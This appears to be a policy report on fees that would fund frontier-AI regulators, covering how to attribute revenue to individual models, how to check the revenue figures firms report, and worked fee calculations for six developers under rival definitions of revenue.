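Most of these methods need only monthly totals for each model, not the contents of anyone's conversations. The records are in several places, and outsiders see very little of them.

| Use of the model | Record that identifies it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens bought from the developer | Invoice for each model | Developer and customer |
| Tokens bought through a cloud company | Line on the cloud bill | Cloud company and customer |
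| Subscription | Log of tokens by model and plan | Developer |
| Another company's product | Token invoices, or a licence and a log of requests | That company, and partly the developer |
| Open model run by a host | Host's invoices | Host and customer |
| Use by the developer's own staff | Computing logs | Developer |

Developers probably have better subscription records than their public accounts suggest. OpenAI applies different usage rates to different models, so it has to count each customer's tokens by model. A developer that sells unlimited use for a flat price has less need for these counts, and a regulator might have to tell it in advance which totals to keep.

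Most public data give revenue by company, not by model. The run rates that You and Bye collect, for example, are totals for Anthropic and OpenAI. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate revenue by type of customer and by plan, but not by model. They estimate that sales on Amazon's Bedrock were running at $5.5 billion a year in May 2026 and think at least 80% to 90% of its customers used Anthropic's models. Those models' share of sales could be different, because customers can use several models and some spend far more than others. Price lists and release notes show what a model costs and which plans include it, but not how much people use it. A regulator couldn't calculate a fee for each model from these sources.

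### How patent courts value one part of a product

Where no price exists, the regulator has to estimate what the model contributed. American patent courts have had the same problem for well over a century. A patent often covers one feature of a product, and a company that infringes it owes at least a reasonable royalty for that feature. In 1884 the Supreme Court required patent holders to give evidence separating the value of the patented feature from the value of the product's other features.

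The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, has developed several rules for doing this. It held in *LaserDynamics, Inc. v. Quanta Computer, Inc.* that a royalty calculation should normally start from the smallest saleable unit that contains the invention. If that unit also has other features, the patent holder must divide its value further. For AI, this would mean starting with the tokens or the assistant, not with the phone or office software that includes it.

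The exception is the entire market value rule, which lets a patent holder use the revenue of the whole product if the patented feature drives customers to buy it. The Federal Circuit applies the rule strictly. In *Power Integrations, Inc. v. Fairchild Semiconductor* (2018), a jury had awarded $139.8 million over a feature of power-supply chips. Many customers needed the feature to meet the US government's Energy Star standard, and some had asked for it. The court still threw out the award. Even if customers wouldn't have bought the chips without the patented feature, the patent holder also had to show that the chips' other valuable features didn't affect demand, and it hadn't.

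By that reasoning, tracing all of a programming tool's revenue to a frontier model would ignore the other parts that customers need. The tool may be worthless without the model, as is often argued, but it may be equally worthless without the software that lets the model read and edit files. The entire market value rule would suit a plain chatbot much better, since the customer is paying for little besides the model.

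Patent experts also compare products with and without the feature, and look at what companies have paid for similar rights. In the Federal Circuit case *Willis Electric Co., Ltd. v. Polygroup Ltd* (2026), an expert used both methods to value a connector for artificial Christmas trees with built-in lights. The patent holder earned $24 on a tree with its connector and $4 on one without, a difference of $20. The same comparison for the infringer's trees gave $4.30. Existing licences suggested $2 to $5. The expert combined these into a range of $2 to $20 and chose $5, after considering factors such as the invention's importance and the alternatives to it.

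The infringer objected that many of the more expensive trees also had other premium features, which could explain part of the $20. The court still upheld the award of more than $40 million, holding that such estimates are never exact and that a jury can choose between reasonable ones. A regulator could similarly compare the price of a plan with a frontier model to that of one without, but it would face the same objection if the more expensive plan also included more storage or faster answers.

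Licences are useful evidence only if they show what the parties agreed to pay. The Federal Circuit considered this issue in EcoFactor v. Google, which it decided in May 2025 by eight votes to two. EcoFactor had won about $20 million over a patent on smart thermostats. Its expert testified that three other companies had agreed to pay a certain royalty per thermostat. But each had paid a single lump sum, and the contracts recorded only that EcoFactor believed the sum reflected that rate. According to the opinion, reprinted in EcoFactor's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025), two of the contracts stated that the payment did not depend on sales. EcoFactor's chief executive supported the rate but hadn't seen the companies' sales figures. The court ordered a new trial on damages.

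The two dissenting judges thought the evidence was good enough for a jury to weigh. Comparative Patent Remedies' *Some Thoughts on EcoFactor* (2025) defends the majority on the ground that a patent holder could otherwise create its own evidence by writing a favourable rate into a contract. The court had excluded the question of apportionment and ruled only on whether the licences supported the expert's claim, although Crouch (2026) describes the case as one about insufficient apportionment.

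A developer's contracts call for even more caution than EcoFactor's licenses, because EcoFactor's licensees had some reason to resist a high rate. If a phone maker pays $1 billion for several models, it may not care whether the contract assigns $50 million or $900 million of that to the frontier model, because it pays the same total. The developer could then choose whichever figure lowered its fee. Records of how much the phone maker used each model would be better evidence.

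Patent holders have the same difficulty when one licence covers many patents. White & Case's *Federal Circuit says where expert evidence is insufficient* describes a case in which an expert claimed without support that "most, if not all" of a lump sum related to two of the licensed patents. The court upheld the decision to award no damages. *Federal Circuit Extends EcoFactor Framework to Patent Damages Apportionment in Jiaxing Decision* (Crouch, 2025) reports that the same court threw out a $14 million award in July 2025 and told the trial court to examine how an expert had divided licences for whole portfolios. When a developer's evidence fails, a regulator could count the whole licence fee instead of none of it, which would give the developer a strong reason to keep proper records.

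Patent law is a better source of rules than of exact figures. Crouch calls the royalty calculation "a form of speculative science fiction", and in the Christmas tree case the top of the expert's range was ten times the bottom. Lawyers can justify the expense of these calculations when tens of millions of dollars depend on the result, but that much would rarely be at stake with a fee as small as Ofcom's.

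### The Shapley value

Economists have a more formal way to divide money that several contributors earned together. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, gives each contributor the average amount it adds to the total, taken over every order in which the contributors could join.

Suppose an AI product consists of a model and some software. The model alone would earn $40, the software alone $10, and the two together $100. If the model comes first, it adds $40 and the software adds $60. If the software comes first, it adds $10 and the model adds $90. The model's average is $65 and the software's is $35, which add up to $100. A counterfactual test would credit the model with $90 and the software with $60, or $150 in total.

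The method requires knowing the revenue that every combination of parts would earn. A product with ten parts has 1,023 possible combinations, and the company has probably sold only a few of them. The regulator would have to estimate the rest, and the developer would know far more than the regulator about which estimates were plausible.

The answer also depends on how someone divides the product into parts. If a model and its software each earn nothing alone and $100 together, each gets $50. If the developer describes the software as two separate parts, and the product needs both, the model gets only $33.33. This cuts the revenue attributed to the frontier model by a third, even though the product and its price are the same.

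## Checking the revenue figures that firms report

Every way of attributing revenue depends on invoices, usage logs and discount records that only the firm has in full. The firm also calculates its own fee base, and it pays less if the figure is too low. Ofcom has now collected and checked such figures once, and its experience can help regulators decide what to ask for.

### What Ofcom asks for

Regulations from 2025 require a provider to send Ofcom its qualifying worldwide revenue (QWR) and evidence for the figure. Ofcom generally expects a spreadsheet showing the calculation and a commentary explaining the main assumptions. In the first year, it had fewer questions for providers that sent both, especially those with several services and kinds of revenue.

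The spreadsheet should identify the source of the revenue data and include extracts from it where possible. If QWR differs from the revenue in the provider's financial statements, the provider should explain the main differences. This explanation, called a reconciliation, is probably the most useful thing a regulator can ask for. Suppose the company in the earlier example, which has a social network, a film library and warehouses, reports QWR of £780 million.

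| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue in the financial statements | £3,200m |
| Less warehouses | £2,000m |
| Less film rentals | £300m |
| QWR the regulator would expect | £900m |
| QWR the company reported | £780m |
| Unexplained difference | £120m |

The company may have deducted the commission it pays to advertising agencies. Ofcom doesn't allow that deduction if the accounts treat the commission as a cost. Without the reconciliation, £780 million would have looked as plausible as £900 million.

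A senior manager must also sign a declaration. In Ofcom's draft wording, the manager affirms "to the best of my knowledge and belief" that the evidence is accurate and complete in all material respects. Having to sign gives the manager a reason to ask questions first, but the declaration adds no evidence, and its wording allows for honest mistakes.

Audited accounts are only a partial check on the revenue figures that firms report. The law firm Bristows (2025) listed them as an example of source data in its summary of the evidence that Ofcom proposed to require. But an auditor who has approved total revenue of £3.2 billion hasn't necessarily checked how the company divided it between posts and films. That division requires most of the judgement, and Ofcom doesn't ask for an auditor's opinion on it in its reminder to providers.

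### Faults in the first year's returns

After reviewing the first notifications, Ofcom published a reminder in 2026. Some providers had left out evidence that its guidance recommends, or hadn't explained why they departed from it. Ofcom didn't publish how many providers made each mistake or how much revenue was involved, so the reminder isn't evidence that anyone underpaid. The first column of the table below lists the reminder's main points, and the other two suggest why each matters and how a regulator could spot the problem.

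| Fault | Why it matters | How it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Missing services | A service that earns nothing itself may bring in revenue elsewhere | The company's websites and apps include services that aren't in the return |
| No split between relevant and other parts | Nobody can test how much revenue the provider left out | The return gives one total for a mixed service |
| Unexplained omission of revenue | Income such as data licensing may belong in QWR | The accounts contain a type of revenue that the spreadsheet lacks |
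| Costs deducted from revenue | The fee base becomes closer to profit | Reported revenue is below the figure in the accounts |
| Unsuitable exchange rate | The provider could pick a favourable day | The rate differs from a central bank's yearly average |

The exchange rate matters most near the threshold. Suppose a provider has QWR of $320 million, and the pound averaged $1.28 over the year but reached $1.34 on one day. The provider owes the fee if its QWR is converted at the average rate, which gives £250 million, but owes nothing at the one-day rate, which gives £239 million.

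Ofcom also wants providers to explain the geographic scope of their figures. A company that reported only its UK revenue could leave out most of its QWR even if its arithmetic were correct.

One provider's error changes every other provider's bill. If the £120 billion total in the earlier example had left out £6 billion of one provider's revenue, the correct tariff would have been 0.0238% instead of 0.025%, and another provider with £2 billion in revenue would have paid about £24,000 too much. MLex reported that Ofcom's final charging principles include rules for overpayments and underpayments.

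### What Ofcom can do about a poor return

Ofcom's first step is a statutory information request, which the provider has to answer. In September 2026, Ofcom fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and a further £30,000 for not responding to such a request (Ofcom, 2026). The case did not concern fees, but it shows that Ofcom will impose a separate penalty for failing to respond. Koopman (2026) reports in *Tech giants face tougher Ofcom demands after High Court ruling* that the ruling will also make it harder for Meta, TikTok and X to resist Ofcom's demands for online safety data.

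If a provider answers but Ofcom is still not satisfied with its figure, Ofcom can determine the QWR itself. It can also take enforcement action when a provider fails to meet its legal duties. Departing from the guidance, which sets out Ofcom's expectations, is not automatically a breach, because those duties come from the Act and regulations.

Collecting money is harder when a company is abroad. Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, told a House of Lords committee that recovering payments from overseas sites with no UK assets can be particularly challenging. Griffiths (2026) explained in *Online Safety Act* that Ofcom can't ask a court to disrupt a site's business just because it hasn't paid a fine. Unpaid fees would presumably be just as hard to recover. The problem is smaller with frontier developers because they have large customers and offices to lose. New York can also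 bar a developer that hasn't paid from operating in the state.

### Private developers and run-rate figures

OpenAI doesn't publish accounts, so most of what outsiders know about its 2025 finances comes from a leak. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron) reported revenue of $13.07 billion, based on audited documents that the *Financial Times* also verified. Even after the leak, Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, found it hard to know what to think of the figures.

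A regulator with Ofcom's powers could have demanded the audited accounts, which already existed, without relying on a leak. It would still have lacked the help of investors and analysts, who compare a listed company's quarterly figures and notice inconsistencies. OpenAI may soon publish such figures, since Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects the company to list its shares in 2027.

Dubach grades AI revenue figures by the quality of their source, and a regulator could rank evidence similarly. An A is an audited figure for a business segment, and a B is a dollar amount that an executive gave on an earnings call. Lower grades cover press releases, named-source journalism and comments by chief executives, and an F is an outside estimate or a company's own classification. Only $63 billion to $73 billion of Dubach's roughly $123 billion total came from A and B sources. Dubach calls both grades "audit-grade",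 which overstates the reliability of earnings calls, and a fee regulator should insist on evidence closer to an A.

A developer without finished accounts might offer its run rate instead. OpenAI's was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, about 50% more than the revenue it recognised that year. At a tariff of 0.025%, the fee would be $5 million on the run rate and $3.27 million on recognised revenue. OpenAI would have no reason to volunteer the higher figure, but a regulator that estimated the company's fee from news reports could easily use it.

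When sales are falling, the run rate favours the developer. Suppose monthly sales drop steadily from $60 million in January to $38 million in December. The developer recognises $588 million for the year, above New York's $500 million threshold, but its December run rate is only $456 million.

Run rates are still useful as a check on recognised revenue, because a large gap between the two would be a reason to ask why. Anthropic's run rate reached $47 billion in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The company recognised $11.6 billion in revenue from April to June, or $46.4 billion annualised, so the two figures agree closely.

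Preliminary figures for recognised revenue are less of a problem. In late October, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, while the company's accounts showed $16.956 billion. With a 0.025% fee, the difference would change the amount owed by $39,000, which the regulator could correct the following year.

### Sales to investors

AI developers often do business with companies that own part of them. In 2025, SoftBank paid OpenAI $867 million and Microsoft paid it $303 million, together about 9% of OpenAI's revenue according to Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up*. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion that year, half its costs. A developer can therefore spend invested money on computing, and some of an investor's money can also return to the developer as revenue.

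This doesn't make the $1.17 billion false. An investor can have a real use for a model, and the tokens it buys need as much supervision as anyone else's. A regulator should keep such sales in the fee base, but check that an unconnected customer would have paid a similar price.

The price could be too high or too low. Suppose an investor puts $1 billion into a developer and agrees to buy $300 million of tokens that it doesn't need. At a rate of 0.025%, the developer's fee rises by $75,000, which it would willingly pay to show other investors $300 million more in sales. Its competitors' fees fall slightly. Alternatively, the investor could put in $1.3 billion and receive the tokens free. If the developer records the whole payment as investment, $300 million is left out of the fee base.

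Accounting rules prevent some of this. Under the US revenue standard, a seller that pays its own customer normally has to subtract the payment from revenue, unless it receives something distinct in return at a fair price. Companies also have to disclose significant dealings with related parties, which is why the Microsoft and SoftBank payments appear in OpenAI's accounts. But auditors look for errors large enough to mislead investors about the company as a whole, and $300 million could be too small for that.

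A regulator could ask each developer for its sales to every large shareholder, the price per token on those sales and the price similar customers paid. It should also ask for a list of the developer's largest customers by revenue. Morningstar's interviewee listed customer concentration among the things investors couldn't see before Anthropic's prospectus became public.

### Credits

Cloud credits are vouchers that a customer can spend on computing or models. Suppose a cloud company gives a start-up $100,000 of credits, and the start-up spends them all on Claude. If the cloud company still pays Anthropic for the tokens, Anthropic earns revenue even though the start-up paid nothing. A fee based on the customer's price would miss this sale, so the fee should count whatever the cloud company paid on the customer's behalf. If Anthropic had given away the credits itself, there would be no revenue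 to count because nobody would have paid.

A developer normally recognises revenue from prepaid credits as customers use them. If a company buys $1,000 of credits in December and uses $300 of them by the end of the year, the developer normally recognises $300 that year. A return based on cash received would wrongly show the full $1,000. The regulator can find the mistake by comparing the return with the accounts, where the unused $700 appears as a liability.

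### Moving revenue between product lines

A developer can also lower its fee base by changing how it classifies its sales, much as Spotify lowered its royalties by reporting its music subscription as a bundle. No comparable case is known for an AI fee, but the method would be simple. A developer could rewrite a contract for $8 million of tokens and $2 million of technical support as one for $5 million of each. The customer would still pay $10 million, but the developer's reported AI revenue would fall by $3 million.

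Firms often have ordinary commercial reasons for changes that move revenue from one line to another. Anthropic, for example, announced that some automated use of Claude would draw on a separate credit at token prices instead of on the customer's flat subscription. That moves revenue between the subscription and token lines. A fee on AI models should count both, but the change would matter if the regulator used different methods for each.

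The regulator can separate real changes in sales from relabelling by having the firm recalculate last year's revenue under this year's definitions. Suppose a developer reported $5 billion of AI revenue last year and $4.6 billion this year, but last year's figure would have been $3.9 billion under the new definitions. Sales therefore grew by $700 million, and relabelling removed $1.1 billion, which the developer should explain.

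The regulator can also check for this by comparing usage with bills. If a customer buys twice as many tokens and its token bill falls by half, the price per token has dropped by three-quarters. That could be a real discount, but the regulator should check whether the firm raised its prices for other things the customer buys.

### Comparing a return with other records

When an AI firm sells through a cloud company, both firms keep records of the sale. Amazon's and Google's records for 2025 should therefore match Anthropic's figures of roughly $2.16 billion in customer bills for Claude and $351 million in commission. If they showed $2.5 billion in bills, the regulator could ask about the $340 million difference.

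The public figures for OpenAI show why this check is worth doing. If the $303 million from Microsoft was OpenAI's 20% share of sales of its models on Microsoft's cloud, customers spent about $1.5 billion on them there in 2025. Dubach estimated that these sales had reached $11 billion a year by the spring of 2026. OpenAI's total run rate that spring was only about twice its 2025 revenue, so growth is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap. The companies may have offset some payments against each other, the $303 million may cover only part of their dealings, or Dubach's estimate may be too high. Outsiders can't tell which, but a regulator could ask Microsoft for its total sales of OpenAI's models.

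For direct sales, the regulator can multiply tokens by price:

expected revenue = tokens billed × average list price × (1 − average discount)

If a developer billed 1,000 trillion tokens at an average list price of $4 per million and gave average discounts of 10%, it should have earned about $3.6 billion. A reported figure of $3.5 billion is close enough, but $2.5 billion would suggest missing sales, larger discounts than the developer disclosed, or revenue reported on another line. This check only tests whether the return is plausible, because the developer also supplies the token count.

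Comparing reported revenue with costs is a rougher test, but one that is harder to manipulate because suppliers also have records of those costs. OpenAI's cost of revenue, which includes the computing it uses to serve customers, rose from $2.65 billion in 2024 to $7.5 billion in 2025, while its revenue rose from $3.7 billion to $13.07 billion. If reported revenue had stayed flat while costs nearly tripled, a regulator would have had reason to investigate.

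Filings with other regulators are another way to check reported revenue. Cape Fear Advisors found 999 documents naming Anthropic in the US securities database between 1 January and 17 July 2026. Anthropic had filed none of these, but its partners had disclosed parts of its business in their own filings. Anthropic now files too, but the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. Assurance that the figures are accurate comes from the auditor and from the legal risk of misleading investors.

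Two correct filings can also contain different figures if they cover different years, currencies or parts of the group. A regulator should therefore ask an AI developer to reconcile them. If the developer reports $12 billion to New York and $9 billion to a British regulator for the same year, it should be able to list the items that make up the $3 billion difference.

### How much checking is worth the cost

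At a tariff of 0.025%, an audit that finds £100 million of missing revenue recovers only £25,000 in fees. An audit that costs £250,000 has to find £1 billion to cover its cost. When Ofcom consulted on the fee, it thought the tariff would be about 0.02% and should not exceed 0.05%, according to Mondaq. Even at 0.05%, the audit would have to find £500 million.

The case for auditing is weaker still when fees only cover the regulator's costs. Finding £1 billion of unreported revenue then shifts £250,000 in fees from other firms to the firm that left it out, without increasing the total the regulator collects. The audit also adds £250,000 to the costs that all the firms share. Its benefits are that it treats firms fairly and discourages future omissions.

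Very small fees hardly justify any checking. Ofcom charges video-on-demand services by turnover band and received a total of £75,448 from them in 2025/26, which is less than a single detailed audit could cost.

A regulator that audits few firms can still discourage false returns if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a firm saves £25,000 in fees by leaving out £100 million of revenue and has a one in ten chance of being caught. If it would have to pay the £25,000 plus a penalty when caught, the penalty would need to exceed £225,000 for cheating to lose money on average. A fine of £30,000, like the one for the unanswered information request, would be far too small. A listed developer would also risk much greater losses if investors learned that it had falsified its figures.

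The regulator could therefore require a spreadsheet, a commentary and a reconciliation from every firm, since the firm bears most of the cost and a small team can review the results. It could save full audits for the largest payers, firms just below the threshold and firms whose AI revenue falls while their usage rises. It should also fully check a firm's revenue figure before basing a fine on it, because far more money is then at stake.

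## Calculating the fee under rival definitions of revenue

Once a regulator has revenue figures it trusts, it can calculate each developer's fee. Doing this calculation with a real budget and real companies shows how much each fee depends on what counts as revenue.

### A budget of $100 million

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests leading models before their release. Taxpayers fund it, so developers don't pay for the testing. Its *About* page lists funding of £66 million per financial year, or about $89 million at the October 2026 exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

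More recent announcements suggest a larger budget. The government's 2025 spending review gave AISI £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The money came from a £2 billion AI package covering the four years from 2026-27, according to Highways Magazine. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October. Spread evenly over the four years, the two sums would come to £90 million a year, or about $121 million.

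The American equivalent, CAISI, might cost a similar amount. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, who annotated OpenAI's blueprint for a federal AI law, thinks a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI.

Suppose a regulator has to recover $100 million a year. Each developer's bill in millions of dollars then equals its percentage share of the total. If the regulator had to recover AISI's £66 million instead, every bill would be about 11% lower.

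### Revenue of six developers

The six developers here are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Where the fee is based on group turnover, the last four are counted under their parent groups.

| Developer | Group turnover | AI revenue as booked | AI revenue at the customer's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | $400bn | $15bn (assumed) | $15bn (assumed) |
| Microsoft | $300bn | $37bn | $26bn (estimate) |
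| Meta | $200bn | $5bn (assumed) | $5bn (assumed) |
| SpaceX (xAI) | $19bn | $1bn (upper limit) | $1bn (upper limit) |
| Anthropic | $30bn | $30bn | $30bn |
| OpenAI | $25bn | $25bn | $33bn (estimate) |
| Total | $974bn | $113bn | $110bn |

Turnover for Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta is rounded from their published results for calendar 2025, and SpaceX's $18.67 billion is also for 2025. The Anthropic and OpenAI figures are run rates from the end of March 2026, when You and Bye put their combined total at around $55 billion. Using their 2025 revenue would have mixed the effect of the definition with that of rapid growth. A real fee should use recognised revenue for the same period from every firm, but not all six publish it for AI.

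Microsoft's $37 billion is its AI revenue in Dubach's spring 2026 comparison. The last column excludes the $11 billion of this that Dubach estimated came from reselling OpenAI's models. OpenAI's figure in that column includes the $8 billion that Albergotti's source said gross reporting would add. The two adjustments come from different estimates and don't match exactly.

Google's and Meta's AI revenue is harder to estimate because they don't disclose it. Dubach put the undisclosed AI revenue of all listed companies, including these two, at $15 billion to $25 billion. The table uses the midpoint, with an assumed split of three-quarters to Google and one-quarter to Meta. An estimate by You and Bye put xAI's revenue below $1 billion a year before SpaceX bought it, so $1 billion is an upper limit based on old figures. It excludes SpaceX's revenue from renting servers to Anthropic.

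### The bills

For the three revenue bases, the regulator divides $100 million by the total in each column to get the tariff, as Ofcom does.

| Developer | Equal shares | Group turnover | AI revenue as booked | AI revenue at the customer's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.7m | $41.1m | $13.3m | $13.6m |
| Microsoft | $16.7m | $30.8m | $32.7m | $23.6m |
| Meta | $16.7m | $20.5m | $4.4m | $4.5m |
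| SpaceX (xAI) | $16.7m | $2.0m | $0.9m | $0.9m |
| Anthropic | $16.7m | $3.1m | $26.5m | $27.3m |
| OpenAI | $16.7m | $2.6m | $22.1m | $30.0m |
| Tariff | none | 0.0103% | 0.0885% | 0.0909% |

The choice between group turnover and AI revenue matters most. Switching from turnover to AI revenue as booked moves $45 million of the $100 million, mainly from Alphabet and Meta to Anthropic and OpenAI, whose bills increase more than eightfold. New York's law doesn't define developers' shares, so Anthropic's bill could depend heavily on how the state interprets the law.

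Putting partner sales on a common basis shifts only $9 million in fees, almost all of it from Microsoft to OpenAI. The other four bills change by less than $1 million each. The much-discussed accounting dispute between Anthropic and OpenAI matters much less to this fee than whether Google has to pay it on search advertising revenue.

Equal shares are hardest on xAI. A bill of $16.7 million is at least 1.7% of its assumed AI revenue, compared with 0.06% of Anthropic's.

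### How much the estimates matter

The AI revenue bills for the large groups are unreliable because their inputs are poor. If Google kept the same three-quarters share, its bill at the customer's price would be $10.7 million at the bottom of Dubach's range and $16.3 million at the top.

How the regulator apportions advertising revenue to AI could shift more than twice as much money as the choice between gross and net revenue. If it attributed 10% of Alphabet's and Meta's total turnover to AI, Alphabet's AI revenue would rise from $15 billion to $40 billion and Meta's from $5 billion to $20 billion. Alphabet would then pay $26.7 million and Meta $13.3 million, and the other four firms would together pay $22 million less.

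Some of Microsoft's AI revenue may come from renting out servers. If half of the remaining $26 billion came from server rental and the regulator excluded it, Microsoft's bill would fall from $23.6 million to $13.4 million, and OpenAI's would rise to $34 million.

Anthropic's revenue also depends on how it is measured. The company recognised $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, as Nolan reported, and $11.6 billion of that came in the second quarter. That leaves $4.7 billion for the first quarter, or $18.8 billion annualised, well below the $30 billion run rate at the end of that quarter. Using the lower figure for Anthropic alone would cut its bill from $27.3 million to $19 million. The regulator therefore has to use the same measure for every firm, or it will make an error about as large as the one it corrected for partner sales.

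Each firm's fee also depends on which other firms pay. Amazon, which also trains models, had turnover of roughly $700 billion in 2025. If the fee were based on group turnover, adding Amazon would cut every other firm's bill by 42%, because Amazon would pay $41.8 million. If the fee were based on AI revenue at the customer's price, Amazon would pay only about $6.8 million. That figure uses the $8 billion left after subtracting Claude sales from Dubach's estimate for Amazon's cloud.

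### The same bill on revenue from two years earlier

Ofcom's fee for 2026/27 uses each firm's 2024 revenue, as the firm books it. Applying the same timetable to the AI developers requires their figures for 2024.

OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was $3.7 billion. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold to about $4.6 billion in 2025, so its 2024 revenue was about $0.4 billion. Microsoft told investors in January 2025 that its AI business had passed a run rate of $13 billion, roughly a third of its spring 2026 figure. The table uses that $13 billion, which probably overstates Microsoft's AI revenue for 2024. For Google, Meta and xAI, the table assumes that 2024 AI revenue was also a third of the 2026 level.

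| Developer | AI revenue, 2024 | Bill on 2024 revenue | Bill on March 2026 run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | $5bn (assumed) | $20.7m | $13.3m |
| Microsoft | $13bn (estimate) | $53.9m | $32.7m |
| Meta | $1.7bn (assumed) | $7.1m | $4.4m |
| SpaceX (xAI) | $0.3bn (assumed) | $1.2m | $0.9m |
| Anthropic | $0.4bn (estimate) | $1.7m | $26.5m |
| OpenAI | $3.7bn | $15.4m | $22.1m |
| Tariff | | 0.415% | 0.0885% |

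The lag cuts Anthropic's bill by 94% and adds $21 million to Microsoft's. As a share of its current AI revenue, Microsoft would pay about 26 times as much as Anthropic. The rough inputs don't explain this gap, since Anthropic's bill would still be just $2.8 million if the four large groups had earned half as much from AI in 2024 as the table assumes.

OpenAI's revenue grew almost sevenfold between the two columns, yet the lag reduces its bill by only 31%. The reason is that the regulator recovers a fixed sum, so a developer gains from the lag only if it outgrows the others:

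bill on old revenue ÷ bill on current revenue = growth in all firms' revenue ÷ growth in the firm's own revenue

Total revenue grew 4.7-fold. OpenAI's grew 6.8-fold, so it pays 69% of what it would pay on current revenue. Anthropic's grew 75-fold, so it pays 6%. If every developer grew at the same rate, the lag would change the tariff but none of the bills. A developer that grew more slowly than its rivals would pay more than it would on current revenue.

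A revenue threshold makes the effect of a lag larger. Anthropic's 2024 revenue was below the $500 million threshold that New York and California use, so under a two-year lag it would owe nothing for 2026, even though it recognised $33.3 billion in nine months of that year. New York avoids this result because its threshold uses revenue from the previous calendar year.

Even the March figures were soon out of date. By August the two specialists' combined run rate was $105 billion, about $65 billion of it Anthropic's. If the other four firms' revenue had stayed the same, Anthropic's bill would have risen from $26.5 million to $39.9 million.

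A regulator could reduce the lag by charging on the latest four quarters. Anthropic's revenue for the four quarters to September 2026 is about $35.3 billion, around half of its annualised third-quarter revenue. Its calendar 2025 revenue is only 7% of that annualised figure, and its calendar 2024 revenue is less than 1%. Private developers would have to send the regulator quarterly figures, and the regulator would have to correct the bills once the accounts were audited. The extra work seems worthwhile for a fee shared among six firms, though perhaps not for one shared among hundreds.

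### Ability to pay

The strongest practical argument for basing the fee on revenue is that a developer with large sales can afford it. Anthropic's highest bill in the first calculation is $27.3 million. According to Mowshowitz, the company has $131 billion on hand, almost 5,000 times as much.

Profit would be a confusing measure of the same company. Dina reported that Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, but $34 billion of that was an accounting charge. Its operating loss was a little over $8 billion (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). In the first half of 2026, it reported a net loss of $80.7 billion but a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion. Mowshowitz explains that the rising value of Anthropic's shares forced it to revalue notes it had issued to investors. Under a profit cap like the EU's, Anthropic would have owed no fee even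 though its value was rising sharply.

Even for loss-making OpenAI, a $30 million bill is only about 0.3% of its adjusted operating loss for a single quarter.

The rates are also low for customers, since the tariff of 0.0909% comes to less than two cents on a $20 subscription. The tariff is three to four times what Ofcom told providers to expect, because the six developers' AI revenue is smaller than the revenue on which Ofcom charges its fees.

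Supporters of revenue-based fees also point out that companies already keep accounts. This is a good argument for using group turnover, which has the best records, although Alphabet would then pay 13 times as much as Anthropic. The argument is weaker for AI revenue, which better matches the regulated activity but would require new records from the largest groups.

### Testing costs and risk

Revenue is a poor guide to the cost of testing a developer. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have government examiners check every covered developer in five areas, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Examiners would have to cover all five whether the model earns $1 billion or $30 billion.

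If testing each of the six developers cost the same, equal shares would match the costs exactly. Charging on AI revenue at the customer's price would then make OpenAI pay $13.3 million more than its testing costs and xAI $15.8 million less. In practice the costs would differ, because some developers release more models and some models need more work to test, but there's little reason to expect costs to rise with sales.

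The case is less clear for risk. More customers mean more people who might misuse a model and more systems that could fail if it does, so revenue probably tracks some of the danger. It tracks danger poorly when a developer gives its model away or cuts its prices. If a developer halved its token price and customers bought 50% more tokens, its revenue would fall by a quarter even though customers were using the model more.

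Open models, which may earn their developers nothing, are the clearest example. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tests as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Khan adds that a developer can't observe incidents involving an open model once others can download it. A regulator may therefore have to do more of its own testing for models that bring in less revenue.

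A revenue fee also misses models that a company keeps internal. ARI would cover them because a model can become dangerously capable before the public has access to it. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, using AI to improve AI is the core of the company's business plan. The resulting products may earn money later, but the company would pay no revenue fee on the internal work while the risk is building up.

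### A minimum fee or a research spending test

A minimum fee would make developers with no sales contribute. Suppose a seventh developer, which has no revenue and spends $3 billion a year on research, joins the first six. Each of the seven pays a minimum of $4 million, which raises $28 million, and the regulator divides the other $72 million among them in proportion to their AI revenue at the customer's price.

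Another option is to charge each developer on its AI revenue or its spending on AI research, whichever is higher. Suppose, using invented spending figures, that Google and Meta each spend $20 billion on AI research, SpaceX spends $10 billion, and the other three of the original six spend less than they earn from AI.

| Developer | Revenue only | $4m each, then revenue | Higher of revenue and research spending |
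|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | $13.6m | $13.8m | $14.1m |
| Microsoft | $23.6m | $21.0m | $18.3m |
| Meta | $4.5m | $7.3m | $14.1m |
| SpaceX (xAI) | $0.9m | $4.7m | $7.0m |
| Anthropic | $27.3m | $23.6m | $21.1m |
| OpenAI | $30.0m | $25.6m | $23.2m |
| Developer with no sales | nothing | $4.0m | $2.1m |

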